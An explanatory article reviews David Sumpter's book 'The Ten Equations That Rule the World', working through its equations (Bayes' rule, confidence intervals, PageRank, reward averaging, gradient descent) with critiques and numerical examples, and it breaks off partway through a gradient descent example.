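# David Sumpter's "The Ten Equations That Rule the World" and the mathematics of machine learning

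## The book, its ten equations and the group Sumpter calls TEN

*The Ten Equations That Rule the World: And How You Can Use Them Too* is a popular mathematics book by David Sumpter, professor of applied mathematics at Uppsala University in Sweden. Sumpter claims that ten equations, most of them from probability and statistics, underlie modern gambling, finance, social media and artificial intelligence, and that readers can use them in their own decisions. Allen Lane published the book in Britain on 1 October 2020, at 272 pages and £20, according to the listing under Tony Mann's review *The Ten Equations that Rule the World* (2020) in *Times Higher Education*. Publishers Weekly (2021) lists Flatiron's American edition for August 2021, at 256 pages and $28.99.

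Sumpter came to this material through honeybees. His doctoral supervisor at Manchester, Dave Broomhead, kept bees and thought it would be fun to study their societies. Sumpter later helped create the field of collective animal behaviour, which covers how ants, fish and birds move and make decisions in groups. He has also consulted in sports betting and, according to the London School of Economics, which hosted his talk on the book in 2020, worked with football clubs and national teams including Hammarby, Barcelona and England.

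The publishers marketed the book as revealing a secret. On Penguin's page for *The Ten Equations that Rule the World* the equations are "known only by mathematicians - until now"; on Macmillan's page for the American edition they are "known by only the privileged few - until now". Both publishers promise a way of seeing the world that anyone can learn. In a more down-to-earth column for Uppsala University, *The Ten Equations you need to know…*, Sumpter wrote that mathematics can help people decide whether to leave a partner, or how long their children should spend on their phones, and that the calculation is often easy. The reviewer at Publishers Weekly was less sure that anyone could learn from the book, and advised readers who find exponents intimidating to avoid it.

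### The ten equations

Each formula has a nickname that suggests its use. The names and most of the uses below come from Sumpter's Oxford public lecture, *How Learning Ten Equations Can Improve Your Life* (2020).

| Sumpter's name | Standard name | Formula | Main use Sumpter gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | Logistic regression | $P = \dfrac{1}{1+\alpha x^{\beta}}$ | Finding small biases in bookmakers' odds |
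| Judgement | Bayes' rule | $P(M \mid D) = \dfrac{P(D \mid M)P(M)}{P(D \mid M)P(M) + P(D \mid M^c)P(M^c)}$ | Revising a belief when new evidence arrives |
| Confidence | Confidence interval | $h \pm 2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ | Checking whether a betting strategy or a research result is real |
| Skill | Markov assumption | $P(S_{t+1} \mid S_t) = P(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, S_{t-1}, \dots, S_1)$ | Rating footballers |
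| Influencer | Stationary distribution | $A p = p$ | Ranking web pages, and people in a social network |
| Market | Diffusion equation | $dX = h\,dt + f(X)\,dt + \sigma\varepsilon$ | Separating signal, feedback and noise in prices |
| Advertising | Correlation | $r = \dfrac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$ | Aiming adverts at Facebook users |
| Reward | Running average | $Q_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)Q_t + \alpha R_t$ | Choosing what to show a user next; deciding when to give up on a TV series |
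| Learning | Gradient descent | $-\dfrac{d(y-y_\theta)^2}{d\theta}$ | Predicting what YouTube users will watch |
| Universal | Conditional logic | If … then … | Building algorithms |

In the betting equation, $x$ stands for the bookmaker's odds, as in "$x$ to 1 against", and the gambler chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to fit past results. With both set to 1, the formula gives $1/(1+x)$, the chance that the odds imply (one in four at 3 to 1). Other values correct for a bias in the odds. In Bayes' rule, $M$ is a hypothesis, $M^c$ is the case where the hypothesis is false, $D$ is the evidence, and the vertical bar means "given". The confidence equation takes the average $h$ of $n$ observations and their standard deviation $\sigma$, a measure of how widely they scatter, and returns a range around the average. In the market equation, $h$ and $\sigma$ again represent signal and noise, and a price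 $X$ moves by a steady trend, plus a feedback term $f(X)$ for traders reacting to the market, plus a random shock $\varepsilon$.

The skill and influencer equations are related because both use the Markov assumption. If $S_t$ is the state of something at step $t$, the assumption is that once we know the present state, earlier states don't help us predict the next one. A random walker on a network satisfies this assumption because its next hop depends only on where it is now. If $A$ holds the probabilities of hopping from each point to each other point, and $p$ lists the share of time the walker spends at each point in the long run, then $Ap = p$ means that one more hop leaves the shares unchanged.

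The advertising equation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the reward equation, $Q$ is the tracking variable, a running score that moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards each new reward $R$. The learning equation compares an outcome $y$ with a prediction $y_\theta$ that depends on an adjustable number $\theta$, and gives the direction in which to change $\theta$ to shrink the squared error.

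Readers' summaries of the formulas need some care. Zach, a reviewer on Goodreads, typed out seven of them and labelled the influencer equation, $Ap = p$, "Gaussian elimination". Gaussian elimination is a method for solving simultaneous equations and could be used to find $p$, but it is not what the equation expresses. In *How a simple equation rules the world*, an article for *The Big Issue*, Sumpter calls it the stationary distribution of a Markov chain. Zach also gives the confidence equation as $hn \pm 1.96\sigma\sqrt{n}$. This agrees with the version in *The Confidence Equation*, an excerpt from the book on the website Quick and Dirty Tips. Zach's form gives the range for a total over $n$ observations, and the excerpt divides this by $n$ to give the range for the average, rounding 1.96 up to 2. Aaron Schumacher, another Goodreads reviewer, recognised nine of the equations but could not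 find a common name for the tenth, the market equation. Sumpter called it a diffusion equation at Oxford.

The first two chapters seem to have switched order between editions. Betting is Chapter 1 on the companion website, *The Ten Equations*, while several later chapter lists by readers start with judgement.

### Data, model and nonsense

Sumpter wants readers to learn a way of thinking as well as the formulas. In his summary of *The Ten Equations That Rule the World* for the Next Big Idea Club, he sorts thoughts into data, model and nonsense. Data are what a person observes, such as a social media feed or what colleagues do and say; they can be subjective and need not be numbers. A model is how the person reasons about the data. Nonsense, which Sumpter asks readers to take literally as "non-sense", is everything that neither comes from the senses nor helps with the reasoning. His examples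 include daydreams and what goes through people's heads during a favourite song.

A passenger on a plane that begins to shake badly may picture a crash. The shaking is the data and the imagined crash is the model. Sumpter told his Oxford audience that he sees such models rather like a film in his head. The crash model is almost certainly wrong, but it is not nonsense in Sumpter's sense, because the passenger can use the shaking to weigh it against the rival model of a rough flight that lands safely. The passenger's enjoyment of the song in the headphones would be nonsense in this sense, since no amount of shaking is evidence for or against it. Sumpter treats imagining wrong models as a key part of good judgement.

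Sumpter uses the word "model" in two senses. In the plane example it means a hypothesis. In the written summary, where the question is whether someone who behaved badly is a nasty person, it also means the assumed share of nasty people in the population. A statistician would call that share a prior (the probability given to a hypothesis before the new evidence is counted). A beginner who tries to apply the three labels will have to notice the change in meaning.

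Kirk, another Goodreads reviewer, makes the more basic complaint that labelling everything except mathematics and data "non-sense" is a catchy sneer and not an argument. One could reply that it is not a sneer, since Sumpter writes that people should keep their nonsense and merely recognise it as such, but Kirk is right that it is not an argument. In the summary, Sumpter makes the division by definition, which groups moral convictions with daydreams because they neither report an observation nor predict one.

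### TEN and its members

TEN is Sumpter's name for the people who know and use the equations. In his summary, he describes them as a "small group of mathematicians and engineers" who have transformed social media, made large profits in gambling and finance, and designed new artificial intelligence. He writes, "I am a member," and says he has been involved in the group's inner workings for twenty years.

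Sumpter describes people he met along the way rather than listing TEN's members. Marius and Jan are young professional gamblers who found an edge in the Asian betting markets. Mark profits from tiny inefficiencies in share prices, using calculations that take microseconds. Moa Bursell, a colleague of Sumpter's, uses statistics to detect discrimination in hiring. Sumpter also mentions technical experts at Google, Facebook, Snapchat and Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy.

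Mann reports that the book credits TEN with profound achievements over 250 years, although its members do not know that it exists. Sumpter traces the judgement equation to Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman. On the companion website, he says the Oxford statistician Sir David Cox discovered the mathematics behind the more recent betting equation. William Benter made a billion dollars from gambling with it, and Matthew Benham and Tony Bloom took a similar approach to football and bought the clubs they had supported as children, Brentford and Brighton. Sumpter also offers visitors "many other mathematical secrets" on the site's front page, together with the programming behind them.

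### The golden ratio and the single secret number

The talk of secrets is partly a play on Dan Brown's thriller *The Da Vinci Code*, which Sumpter brought up at the start of his Oxford lecture. Brown presents the golden ratio, φ (about 1.618), as a number hidden throughout art and nature. Sumpter said that some of Brown's examples are real and others fake, and that he finds it a lovely idea that a mathematical code lies beneath everything. He spent the last ten minutes of the lecture explaining why no single number could be that code.

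His argument starts from two places where φ does turn up. The first is the golden rectangle, with sides $a+b$ and $a$. Cut off a square of side $a$, and the strip left over, with sides $a$ and $b$, has the same proportions as the original:

$$\frac{a+b}{a} = \frac{a}{b} = \varphi$$

The left-hand side equals $1 + b/a$, and $b/a$ is $1/\varphi$. So $\varphi = 1 + 1/\varphi$, and multiplying through by φ gives

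$$\varphi^2 - \varphi - 1 = 0$$

The positive solution is $(1+\sqrt{5})/2$, or 1.618.

The second place is the Fibonacci sequence, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, where each number is the sum of the two before it: $x_{t+1} = x_t + x_{t-1}$. Divide both sides by $x_t$:

$$\frac{x_{t+1}}{x_t} = 1 + \frac{x_{t-1}}{x_t}$$

The ratio of neighbouring numbers approaches a fixed value, φ, as the sequence grows (13/8 is already 1.625). In the limit, the left side becomes φ and the last term becomes $1/\varphi$, which again gives $\varphi = 1 + 1/\varphi$, with the same quadratic and the same solution.

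The coincidence is easy to explain, since the two problems are the same one presented differently. In a golden rectangle, the ratio of the long side to the short side equals the ratio of the short side to the difference between them. Three consecutive Fibonacci numbers nearly satisfy the same relation, because the largest is the sum of the other two. Sumpter drew a general lesson from this using a question from the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who had asked whether all of mathematics might be a roundabout way of saying that A equals A. Sumpter's answer is yes for mathematics without data. A proof about φ restates its own assumptions, so nobody can learn from it about the structure of their life.

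Sumpter added that the philosophy of mathematics comes to the same answer, but philosophers still dispute it, and Poincaré himself answered no. In *Science and Hypothesis* (1902), he held that mathematical induction takes mathematics beyond bare logic. Induction is the step from "true of the first number, and of each number after one for which it is true" to "true of them all". Sumpter needs only the weaker claim that a theorem about rectangles is not enough to identify which objects in the world are golden rectangles, because somebody has to measure them.

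This is also how Sumpter can reject one secret number and still recommend ten equations. Nine of the ten need data. A passenger on a shaking plane, for example, can't use Bayes' rule to estimate the chance of a crash without a crash rate and some experience of rough flights. The universal equation needs no data, so Sumpter set it apart from the other nine.

### Objections to the framing

Mann, who directs the Greenwich Maths Centre, liked the book but found its title "profoundly irritating". An equation has the form A = B, so he rules out the confidence, learning and universal equations, none of which has an equals sign in the table. Brian Clegg's review for Popular Science Books rejects only the universal equation, "If … then …". The difference is small, because the other two are easy to turn into equations. The confidence formula needs only "interval =" in front of it, and the change in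 $\theta$ can be set equal to a small multiple of the learning formula. The universal equation has no similar fix. Mann concedes that "equations" may draw in readers whom "expressions" would not.

Mann has a deeper doubt about membership, because members of TEN sometimes have to know the ten equations of the title, while elsewhere the group seems to be older than some of them. In *The Big Issue*, Sumpter describes the influencer equation as 90 years old, and at Oxford he said the reward equation had been around since the 1950s. Nobody could have known all ten in 1850, and Bayes knew one of them. TEN can therefore be 250 years old only as a tradition of people who each found or used some of this mathematics. A group whose members knew all ten equations could be a few decades old at most.

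The formulas are not secret. *Bayesian Inference From The Ground Up* (2023), a draft textbook from the Bayesian Spectacles website, introduces Bayes' theorem to social science undergraduates as the one equation its authors could not avoid. The other nine are also standard in courses on statistics, probability and computing. Clegg recalled encountering similar techniques in a master's degree in operational research, and a data scientist who loved the book wrote on Goodreads that none of the concepts was exactly new. Google's advantage was the record of the web's links gathered by its crawlers, and YouTube had its users' viewing histories. Learning the two companies' formulas does not give a reader that data, and Sumpter's own insistence on combining models with data also suggests that the formulas are not enough.

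Clegg objects to the tone. Calling applied mathematicians a hidden order that runs the world struck him as "both silly and intensely smug", and likely to confirm the prejudices of people already put off by equations. Kirk thought the joke cute at first and then tedious, and complained that some reviewers had taken it literally. Hanie Noor, who counted the book among her best of 2022, may be one of them. Her review on the same page describes TEN as a society whose members call themselves by that name.

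Mann still defends the device because it lets Sumpter comment on how mathematicians deal with everyone else. When Sumpter explains how a gambler beats the odds, he points out that the money ultimately comes from small, ill-informed punters, not from the bookmakers. Because he writes as a member of the group, he has to ask what its members owe the people who lose. This is a real benefit, but it comes from writing as "we", not from the group's secrecy. Sumpter could have put the same question to applied mathematicians under their ordinary name, which would have given Clegg less to dislike.

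## Equations for judging evidence, bets and markets

### Bayes' rule and the shaking aeroplane

Bayes' rule, Sumpter's judgement equation, gives the probability of a hypothesis $M$ after some evidence $D$ has come in:

$$P(M \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid M)P(M)}{P(D \mid M)P(M) + P(D \mid M^c)P(M^c)}$$

The top of the fraction is the chance that the hypothesis $M$ is true and the evidence appears. The bottom adds the chance that the hypothesis is false but the evidence still appears. The result is the proportion of cases with the evidence in which $M$ is true. Bayes died in 1761, and the theorem was published in 1763, according to 1000-Word Philosophy (2022).

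At Oxford, Sumpter gave the passenger on the shaking plane three numbers. About 1 flight in 10 million crashes. A plane that is going to crash is certain to shake. The passenger has flown 100 times and known only one flight this bad, so safe flights shake like this about 1 time in 100. The chance of a crash is then

$$\frac{1 \times 0.0000001}{1 \times 0.0000001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999999} \approx \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

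Counting flights gives the same answer. Out of 10 million flights, about 100,000 shake this badly, and one of those crashes. The shaking makes a crash 100 times more likely than it was at boarding, but still very unlikely.

The 1 in 100 is the least reliable of the three numbers because it rests on a single flight, the current one. If only 1 safe flight in 10,000 shook this badly, the chance of a crash would be 1 in 1,000, and a record of 100 flights can't rule that out. The passenger should still expect to land safely, because the crash rate, which anyone can look up, is so low.

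Sumpter used the same reasoning for medical tests. Suppose 1 person in 100 has a disease, and a test always detects it but also wrongly flags 1 healthy person in 100. Testing 100 people will produce about one true positive and one false one, so a positive result means only a 50% chance of being ill. He added that the result is much more reliable if only people with symptoms take the test. If seven of the 100 have symptoms, including the one who is ill, a positive result from the same test is right about 94% of the time, because the prior probability of illness has risen from 1 in 100 to 1 in 7.

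### The case for forgiving people

Sumpter also applies the rule to a friend who lets you down, perhaps by being nasty behind your back. He supposes that 5% of people are "idiots", who behave badly half the time, and that the other 95% are nice but slip up 10% of the time. Out of 100 people, 2.5 idiots and 9.5 nice people would let you down on a given occasion, so the chance that your friend is an idiot is 2.5/12, or about 21%. Sumpter concludes in his Next Big Idea Club summary that "whatever your outlook" you should almost always forgive others, at least the first few times.

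The arithmetic doesn't support that. A person's outlook is the prior, and the answer depends heavily on it. An idiot is five times as likely as a nice person to behave badly, so each offence multiplies the odds that someone is an idiot by five, provided the offences are independent. With Sumpter's prior the odds start at 1 to 19 and go to 5 to 19, then 25 to 19, then 125 to 19. Here are the resulting probabilities for his prior and two gloomier ones:

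| Share of idiots assumed | After one offence | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 57% | 87% |
| 1 in 6 | 50% | 83% | 96% |
| 30% | 68% | 91% | 98% |

Someone who thinks that more than 1 person in 6 is an idiot should conclude after a single offence that the offender probably is one. "The first few times" does not hold even on Sumpter's own figures, because the second offence raises the probability above one half.

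Idiots behave well 50% of the time and nice people 90%, so each pleasant meeting multiplies the odds that someone is an idiot by 5/9. One pleasant meeting after the first offence lowers the probability from 21% to 13%, and three lower it to about 4%, less than the starting figure. An old friend with a long record of kindness therefore deserves much more leeway than the new acquaintance in Sumpter's written example. Two snubs in the same bad week count for less than the table suggests, because they may have a single cause.

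The figure also depends on what the person did, although Sumpter told his Oxford audience that it was only 20% whatever the offence. If nice people did this 1% of the time instead of 10%, with everything else unchanged, the figure would be 72%.

Sumpter answered some of this in the lecture, saying that the numbers mattered less than considering the alternative explanation, which people tend not to do when they feel slighted. This is good advice whatever prior we choose. Someone who never considers that nice people make mistakes has in effect set the 10% to zero, and so must conclude that every offender is an idiot. But the advice is much weaker than a mathematical case for forgiveness. Whether to forgive also depends on the consequences of being wrong. A 21% chance that someone is an idiot is low enough to keep inviting them to dinner, but probably too high to lend them your savings.

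### Finding an edge, and knowing that it is real

The friend's prior is a guess, but a gambler can start from the bookmaker's public odds and try to find where they are slightly wrong.

A winning bet of one unit at odds of $x$ to 1 earns a profit of $x$, so the bet is fair when $xp = 1-p$, where $p$ is the chance of winning. Solving for $p$ gives the chance implied by the odds, $1/(1+x)$. The betting equation, $p = 1/(1+\alpha x^{\beta})$, corrects this estimate. The Ten Equations' *Odds and probabilities* explains that a bettor cannot beat the bookmaker on the odds alone if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1. Raising $\beta$ above 1 puts the estimated chance above what the odds imply for strong favourites and below it for weak ones. Raising $\alpha$ lowers every estimate.

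Take an invented example. A team is the favourite at 1 to 2, so $x = 0.5$ and the odds imply a 66.7% chance of winning. Suppose past results suggest $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1.2$. The equation then gives 69.7%. A bet of one unit wins 0.5 with that probability and loses 1 otherwise, for an expected profit of

$$0.697 \times 0.5 - 0.303 \times 1 \approx 0.045$$

or 4.5% of the stake.

The confidence equation shows how long the gambler must wait to see this. In the version for totals, the profit after $n$ bets will fall within $hn \pm 1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{n}$ about 95% of the time. The expected profit grows in proportion to $n$, but the effect of luck grows only with $\sqrt{n}$, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. In the example, the average profit per bet, $h$, is 0.045 and its standard deviation, $\sigma$, is 0.69. After 100 bets the range is 4.5 ± 13.5, so a gambler with a real edge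 could easily be losing money. The expected profit overtakes the ± term only after about 900 bets. Even then, the actual profit has only about a 50% chance of exceeding that term, and the gambler needs about 1,800 bets to raise the chance to 80%.

The example is also generous, because it leaves out the bookmaker's margin. *Basics of Betting Markets*, a lecture by the economist Karl Whelan (2026), gives the payout on a bet, including the stake, as $(1-m)/p$, where $m$ is the margin and $p$ is the bookmaker's estimate of the chance of winning. If 1 to 2 were the fair odds and the margin were 3%, the expected profit would fall from 4.5% to 1.4%, and the number of bets would rise from 900 to about 9,100. A margin of 4.3% would eliminate the expected profit.

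Sumpter's own estimates should be tested in the same way. *Fitting the model*, on the companion website The Ten Equations, uses odds from 283 matches at two World Cups and two European Championships. Sumpter removes the margin, then uses logistic regression to find the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the actual results most probable. He gets 1.14 and 1.30. By these estimates, a team with an implied 80% chance wins about 84% of the time, and one with an implied 50% chance wins about 47% of the time. Sumpter writes that he, Marius and Jan knew the differences were big enough to make a profit.

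In the printout on the same page, the 95% interval for $\beta$ runs from 0.80 to 1.79, and the one for $\alpha$, after conversion from its logarithm, from about 0.89 to 1.46. Both intervals contain 1, the value for a bookmaker who makes no error. The tiny p-value for $\beta$ is for the hypothesis that $\beta$ is zero, which would mean that the odds carried no information. The bias that Sumpter found may be real, but 283 matches are too few to show it.

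Sumpter reports in The Ten Equations' *Predictions World Cup 2022* that the three men then bet on the 2018 World Cup and won. That tournament had 64 matches, so at one bet per match, a gambler with the 4.5% edge above would need about 14 World Cups to reach 900 bets. A profit from one World Cup is very weak evidence that the equation works.

By the same arithmetic, the confidence interval in one of Sumpter's examples seems too narrow. His Uppsala column describes Jess, a fictional human rights worker with a worthy job and a horrible boss, who gives each working day between 0 and 5 stars. After a few months her average is 2.1 ± 0.1. If her ratings have a standard deviation of one star, an interval that narrow takes about 380 days of ratings, and 100 days would give ± 0.2. Sumpter's figure would be right only if her ratings varied unusually little. The wider interval would probably be enough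 for her purposes, since 1.9 and 2.3 are both poor scores, but the equation can't determine how many stars a worthy job should get.

### Hiring in Sweden and "statistical correctness"

Sumpter's most serious use of the confidence equation is to detect discrimination. A job applicant who hears nothing back can't tell whether the employer disliked the name or the CV. Sumpter uses the term "statistical correctness" to mean starting from what the data show about society, regardless of one's own experience or opinions. His main example is an experiment by Moa Bursell, a sociologist he counts among the people of TEN.

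Bursell (2007), in *What's in a name?*, describes how she sent pairs of invented applications to employers in the Stockholm area between March 2006 and September 2007. The two applicants in a pair had similar qualifications and were of the same sex. One had a Swedish-sounding name and the other an Arabic name or a non-Muslim name from the Horn of Africa, and Bursell assigned the names at random. If an employer offered an interview, she politely declined. The paper covers 1,776 jobs in 15 occupations, or 3,552 applications:

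| Employer's response | Share of jobs |
|---|---|
| Contacted neither applicant | 59.1% |
| Contacted both | 15.8% |
| Contacted only the Swedish-sounding name | 20.8% |
| Contacted only the foreign-sounding name | 4.3% |

Applicants with Swedish-sounding names got a callback for 36.6% of the jobs and those with foreign-sounding names for 20.1%, a ratio of 1.8.

The confidence equation shows that luck can't explain why employers contacted applicants with Swedish-sounding names more often. Each job scores +1 if the employer contacted only the Swedish-sounding name, −1 if only the foreign-sounding one, and 0 otherwise. The total is 293 ± 39, far from zero. For secondary-school teachers alone, with 90 jobs, it is 6 ± 10, which could easily be chance.

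Sumpter's figures are close to these but a little rounder. He writes that Bursell spent two years applying for over two thousand positions, and that Swedish-sounding names were "twice as likely" to get a callback. The paper gives 18 months and 1,776 jobs, although she may have applied for more than she analysed there. "Twice" matches the paper's second figure, 2.1, which is the average of the ratios for the 15 occupations. Averaging the paper's callback rates across occupations before taking the ratio gives 1.8 again, so "nearly twice" would have been safer.

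Sumpter also calls the result the "statistically correct reality for immigrants in Sweden", which goes further than Bursell did. Her invented applicants wrote fluent Swedish and had finished secondary school in Sweden, so she tested the effect of a name. Many real immigrants would differ from native applicants in other ways. She warned against quoting one rate for the whole labour market. The ratio ranged from 1.2 for secondary-school teachers to 3.6 for assistant nurses, so the overall figure depends on which occupations a researcher picks.

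Later work supports her caution. The working paper abstract for *The making of ethnic segregation in the labor market* (2023) reports that, across 7,051 applications from 2013 to 2019, discrimination fell as the share of foreign-born workers in an occupation rose. According to The Local's *Men with foreign names hit hardest by hiring bias in Sweden* (2026), Bursell and her colleague Magnus Bygren found no gap for cleaners and drivers and a larger one for teachers. In 2007 the pattern was reversed, with ratios of 3.0 for cleaners and 2.6 for drivers. Bursell told the Institute for Futures Studies' *Does your name impact your chances to get a job?* that the overall ratio was 1.9 when she began and 1.6 in her latest study, though differences in method make the two hard to compare.

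The basic finding holds up well, mostly because the names were assigned at random. A confidence interval accounts only for chance. If Bursell had compared real applicants, even a result with a very narrow interval could have reflected differences in their experience or their Swedish.

### Markets with a memory of themselves

The skill equation is the Markov assumption, which says that a prediction can ignore the past once the present state is known. In Portuguese notes on the book posted on Goodreads, André Selonke gives the example of a basketball shot, where the player's talent and everyone's position on the court predict the result better than the last five shots. The hard part is choosing a state that contains everything relevant.

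In the market equation the state is the price $X$:

$$dX = h\,dt + f(X)\,dt + \sigma\varepsilon$$

The drift, the traders' feedback and the noise add up to $dX$, the change in price over a short time $dt$. (Textbooks multiply the noise by $\sqrt{dt}$, which makes no difference when each step is one unit of time.) Without the feedback term, the changes over $n$ steps add up to $hn \pm 1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{n}$, so the confidence equation describes a market in which traders don't react to each other.

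With feedback, good and bad luck no longer cancel in the way that produced the square root. In an invented example, the price has no drift, its daily noise has a standard deviation of 1, and $X$ is the distance it has moved from its starting point. With noise alone, the standard deviation after ten days is $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2, and the chance of a fall of 12 or more is about 1 in 13,500. If traders follow the herd and each day push the price further in the same direction by 10% of the distance it has already moved, then $f(X) = 0.1X$ and an early fall brings on more selling. The standard deviation after ten days rises to 5.2, and the chance of the same fall is about 1 in 90. There are roughly 25 ten-day periods in a trading year, so a fall that would happen once in 540 years with noise alone happens about once in four. If traders instead buy whenever the price drops, $f(X)$ pulls it back and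 large swings become rarer.

Zach says in his Goodreads review that many market analysts missed feedback before the crash of 2008. But they could not have used the equation to predict when a crash was coming, because somebody has to choose $f$, and traders may change their behaviour just after the modeller has measured it. Even the drift is hard to estimate. If a share index gains 7% a year on average with a standard deviation of 16%, it takes about 20 years of data for the total gain to exceed 1.96 standard deviations, even without feedback.

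Selonke's notes include a warning that the biggest problem with people who don't understand mathematics is that they take the results of models literally. The advice drawn from the equation is therefore modest: to expect ups and downs outside your control, not to be carried away by success or disheartened when the crowd disagrees, and to remember that an investment may have a real value you can't yet see.

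Mathematicians can take models literally too. Physics World's *Why do some models behave badly* describes a talk by Emanuel Derman, a physicist who went to work on Wall Street. Derman argued that financial models are metaphors and that modellers must explain the models' shortcomings to everyone else. In 2009 he and the mathematician Paul Wilmott published an oath for modellers, who promise to remember that they didn't make the world and that it doesn't satisfy their equations.

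## Equations behind recommendation systems and neural networks

Traders can upset a market model by changing their behaviour. A search engine or video site affects the people it models more directly, because its calculations determine what they see next. This section covers Sumpter's influencer, advertising, reward and learning equations.

### The random surfer

For Google, the random walker in the influencer equation, $Ap = p$, is someone who surfs the web by clicking links at random. Take a web of three pages, where A links to B and C, B links only to C, and C links only to A. A surfer on A is equally likely to go to B or C, so the long-run shares of time on each page must satisfy

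$$p_A = p_C, \qquad p_B = \tfrac{1}{2}p_A, \qquad p_C = \tfrac{1}{2}p_A + p_B$$

The shares add up to 1, so A has 0.4, B has 0.2 and C has 0.4. A has one incoming link and C has two, but they score the same because C passes its whole share on to A. B also has one incoming link but scores half as much as A, because A divides its share between two pages. So a link is worth the most when it comes from an important page with few other outgoing links.

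Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, called this score PageRank in their 1998 paper *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. Their surfer sometimes gets bored and jumps to a random page, so they don't get stuck on a page with no links. If this happens on 15% of hops, their usual setting, the three shares become 0.39, 0.21 and 0.40.

In *The Big Issue*, Sumpter writes that the whole system of searching rests on "just one equation", which takes account of popularity and not content. That is true of PageRank, but Brin and Page's search engine also used content. It recorded whether each word appeared in a page's title, its address, large or small print, or the text of links pointing to the page. It used this information to score how well a page matched the query, and combined the score with PageRank. With PageRank alone, every query would return the same list.

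Sumpter also describes Google's crawlers as moving between pages at random and so visiting popular ones more often. In the 1998 paper, the crawlers only collect pages and their links, and the random surfer exists only in the calculation.

Sumpter also blames the equation for the way people on Instagram "are popular because they are popular". But $Ap = p$ takes the links in $A$ as fixed and measures who is already popular. Popularity leads to more popularity only if users see who is at the top and then add links to them, which changes $A$. Sumpter may well be right about Instagram, but the feedback he describes is closer to the $f(X)$ in his market equation.

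Recommending videos by popularity alone also worked poorly for YouTube. In its early days, according to a company post about its recommendation system, YouTube ranked videos on a single "Trending" page, and not many people watched them. It now compares users with similar viewing habits, so it may recommend jazz videos to someone who likes tennis if other tennis fans like jazz.

The advertising equation measures the correlation between two interests. Suppose that out of 100 users, 20 like tennis, 20 like jazz and 8 like both, which gives a correlation of 0.25. A tennis fan has a 40% chance of liking jazz, against 15% for everyone else, so an advertiser gains a lot by aiming jazz adverts at tennis fans, even though most of them don't like jazz. The correlation doesn't show that tennis leads people to jazz, since both interests may be more common at a certain age.

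### Keeping score of rewards

The reward equation moves the tracking variable, or running score, $Q$ part of the way towards each new reward $R$:

$$Q_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)Q_t + \alpha R_t$$

Sumpter says media companies use the reward equation to measure engagement. In his own rule for Netflix viewers, he sets $\alpha$ to one half, so the new score is the average of the old score and the latest episode's mark out of 10, rounded up to a whole number. The viewer quits when the score is 7 or below. If a series gets 9 and then 6, the average of 7.5 rounds up to 8, so the viewer keeps watching.

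Sumpter told his Oxford audience that a good show will survive a rating of 6. This is true if the show's score is 9 or 10 at the time, but if the score is 8, a 6 lowers it to exactly 7 and the viewer quits.

In the same lecture, Sumpter said that the score converges to the average reward whatever its starting value. The starting value does fade, since its weight halves with each episode, but the score never settles, because the latest episode always makes up half of it. If the marks alternate between 10 and 6, the average is 8, but the unrounded score ends up alternating between 8.67 and 7.33. When marks vary at random and independently, the standard deviation of the score is $\sqrt{\alpha/(2-\alpha)}$ times that of the marks, or 58% for Sumpter's $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha$ to $1/n$ at the $n$th episode would give the true average, but then a long-running series could get much worse before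 the score moved far.

Rounding up creates a different problem. A series that starts with a 9 and then gets only 7s drops to 8 and stays there, because the average of 8 and 7 rounds up to 8. If the same series had started with a 7, the viewer would have quit after one episode. Rounding down would fix this, but then the viewer would also quit after a 9 followed by a 6.

### Ants on a seesaw

A viewer who quits a series stops finding out whether it has improved. Ants face a similar problem when they look for food. When an ant finds some, it lays a trail of pheromone, a chemical marker, which other ants follow and reinforce. Sumpter treats the trail's strength as a tracking variable for the food at its end.

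In the experiments Sumpter described at Oxford, ants reach a Y-shaped junction with food on both sides. He compared the junction to a seesaw that each ant tips a little towards the side it chooses. If the ants tip it too far, they get stuck on one side even after the better food has moved to the other. If they hardly tip it, they never concentrate on the better food.

Sumpter's model has two reward equations, one for each trail, with a feedback term added to both. He skipped the solution in the lecture, but a simplified version is easy to solve. Let ants choose between the left and right trails in the ratio $Q_L^n : Q_R^n$, where $n$ measures how strongly they respond to pheromone. Each trail's reward is the quality of its food multiplied by the share of ants that choose it. If one food is twice as good as the other, the results are:

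| Response $n$ | Where the ants end up | If the better food changes sides |
|---|---|---|
| ½ (weak) | Two-thirds at the better food, one-third at the worse | The two groups swap sizes |
| 1 (balanced) | Nearly all at the better food | Nearly all switch, as long as a few ants still use the other trail |
| 2 (strong) | Nearly all on one side, which may be the wrong one | They stay put if the old trail is more than twice as strong as the new one |

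The balanced case is the tipping point. Sumpter said that all animals, including people, stay near such a point, and called this a collective fear of missing out. Online, he argued, this means constantly clicking and searching for rewards, which is "incredibly stressful". He advised people to take long rests, as ants do.

The advice is sensible, but the lecture gave little support for extending the argument from ants to social media. Sumpter's other examples were applause, fish and flocks of birds. Earlier in the lecture, he had also played down the harm from screens, citing a study in which heavy use lowered teenagers' reported wellbeing by about 1%, compared with 3% for a bad night's sleep or a missed breakfast.

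### One step of gradient descent

A neural network is a program that turns inputs into predictions using many adjustable numbers called weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the total and passes the result on. The example network in 3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn* takes the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit and gives ten outputs, one for each digit. Its 13,002 adjustable numbers start at random values, so its first predictions are useless.

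The learning equation improves them. The smallest possible case has one weight $w$ and predicts $wx$. Suppose the input $x$ is 2, the correct answer $y$ is 6 and the weight starts at 1. The prediction is 2, so the error is 4 and the squared error is 16. Sumpter's formula gives the direction of improvement:

$$-\frac{d(y-wx)^2}{dw} = 2x(y-wx) = 2 \times 2 \times 4 = 16$$

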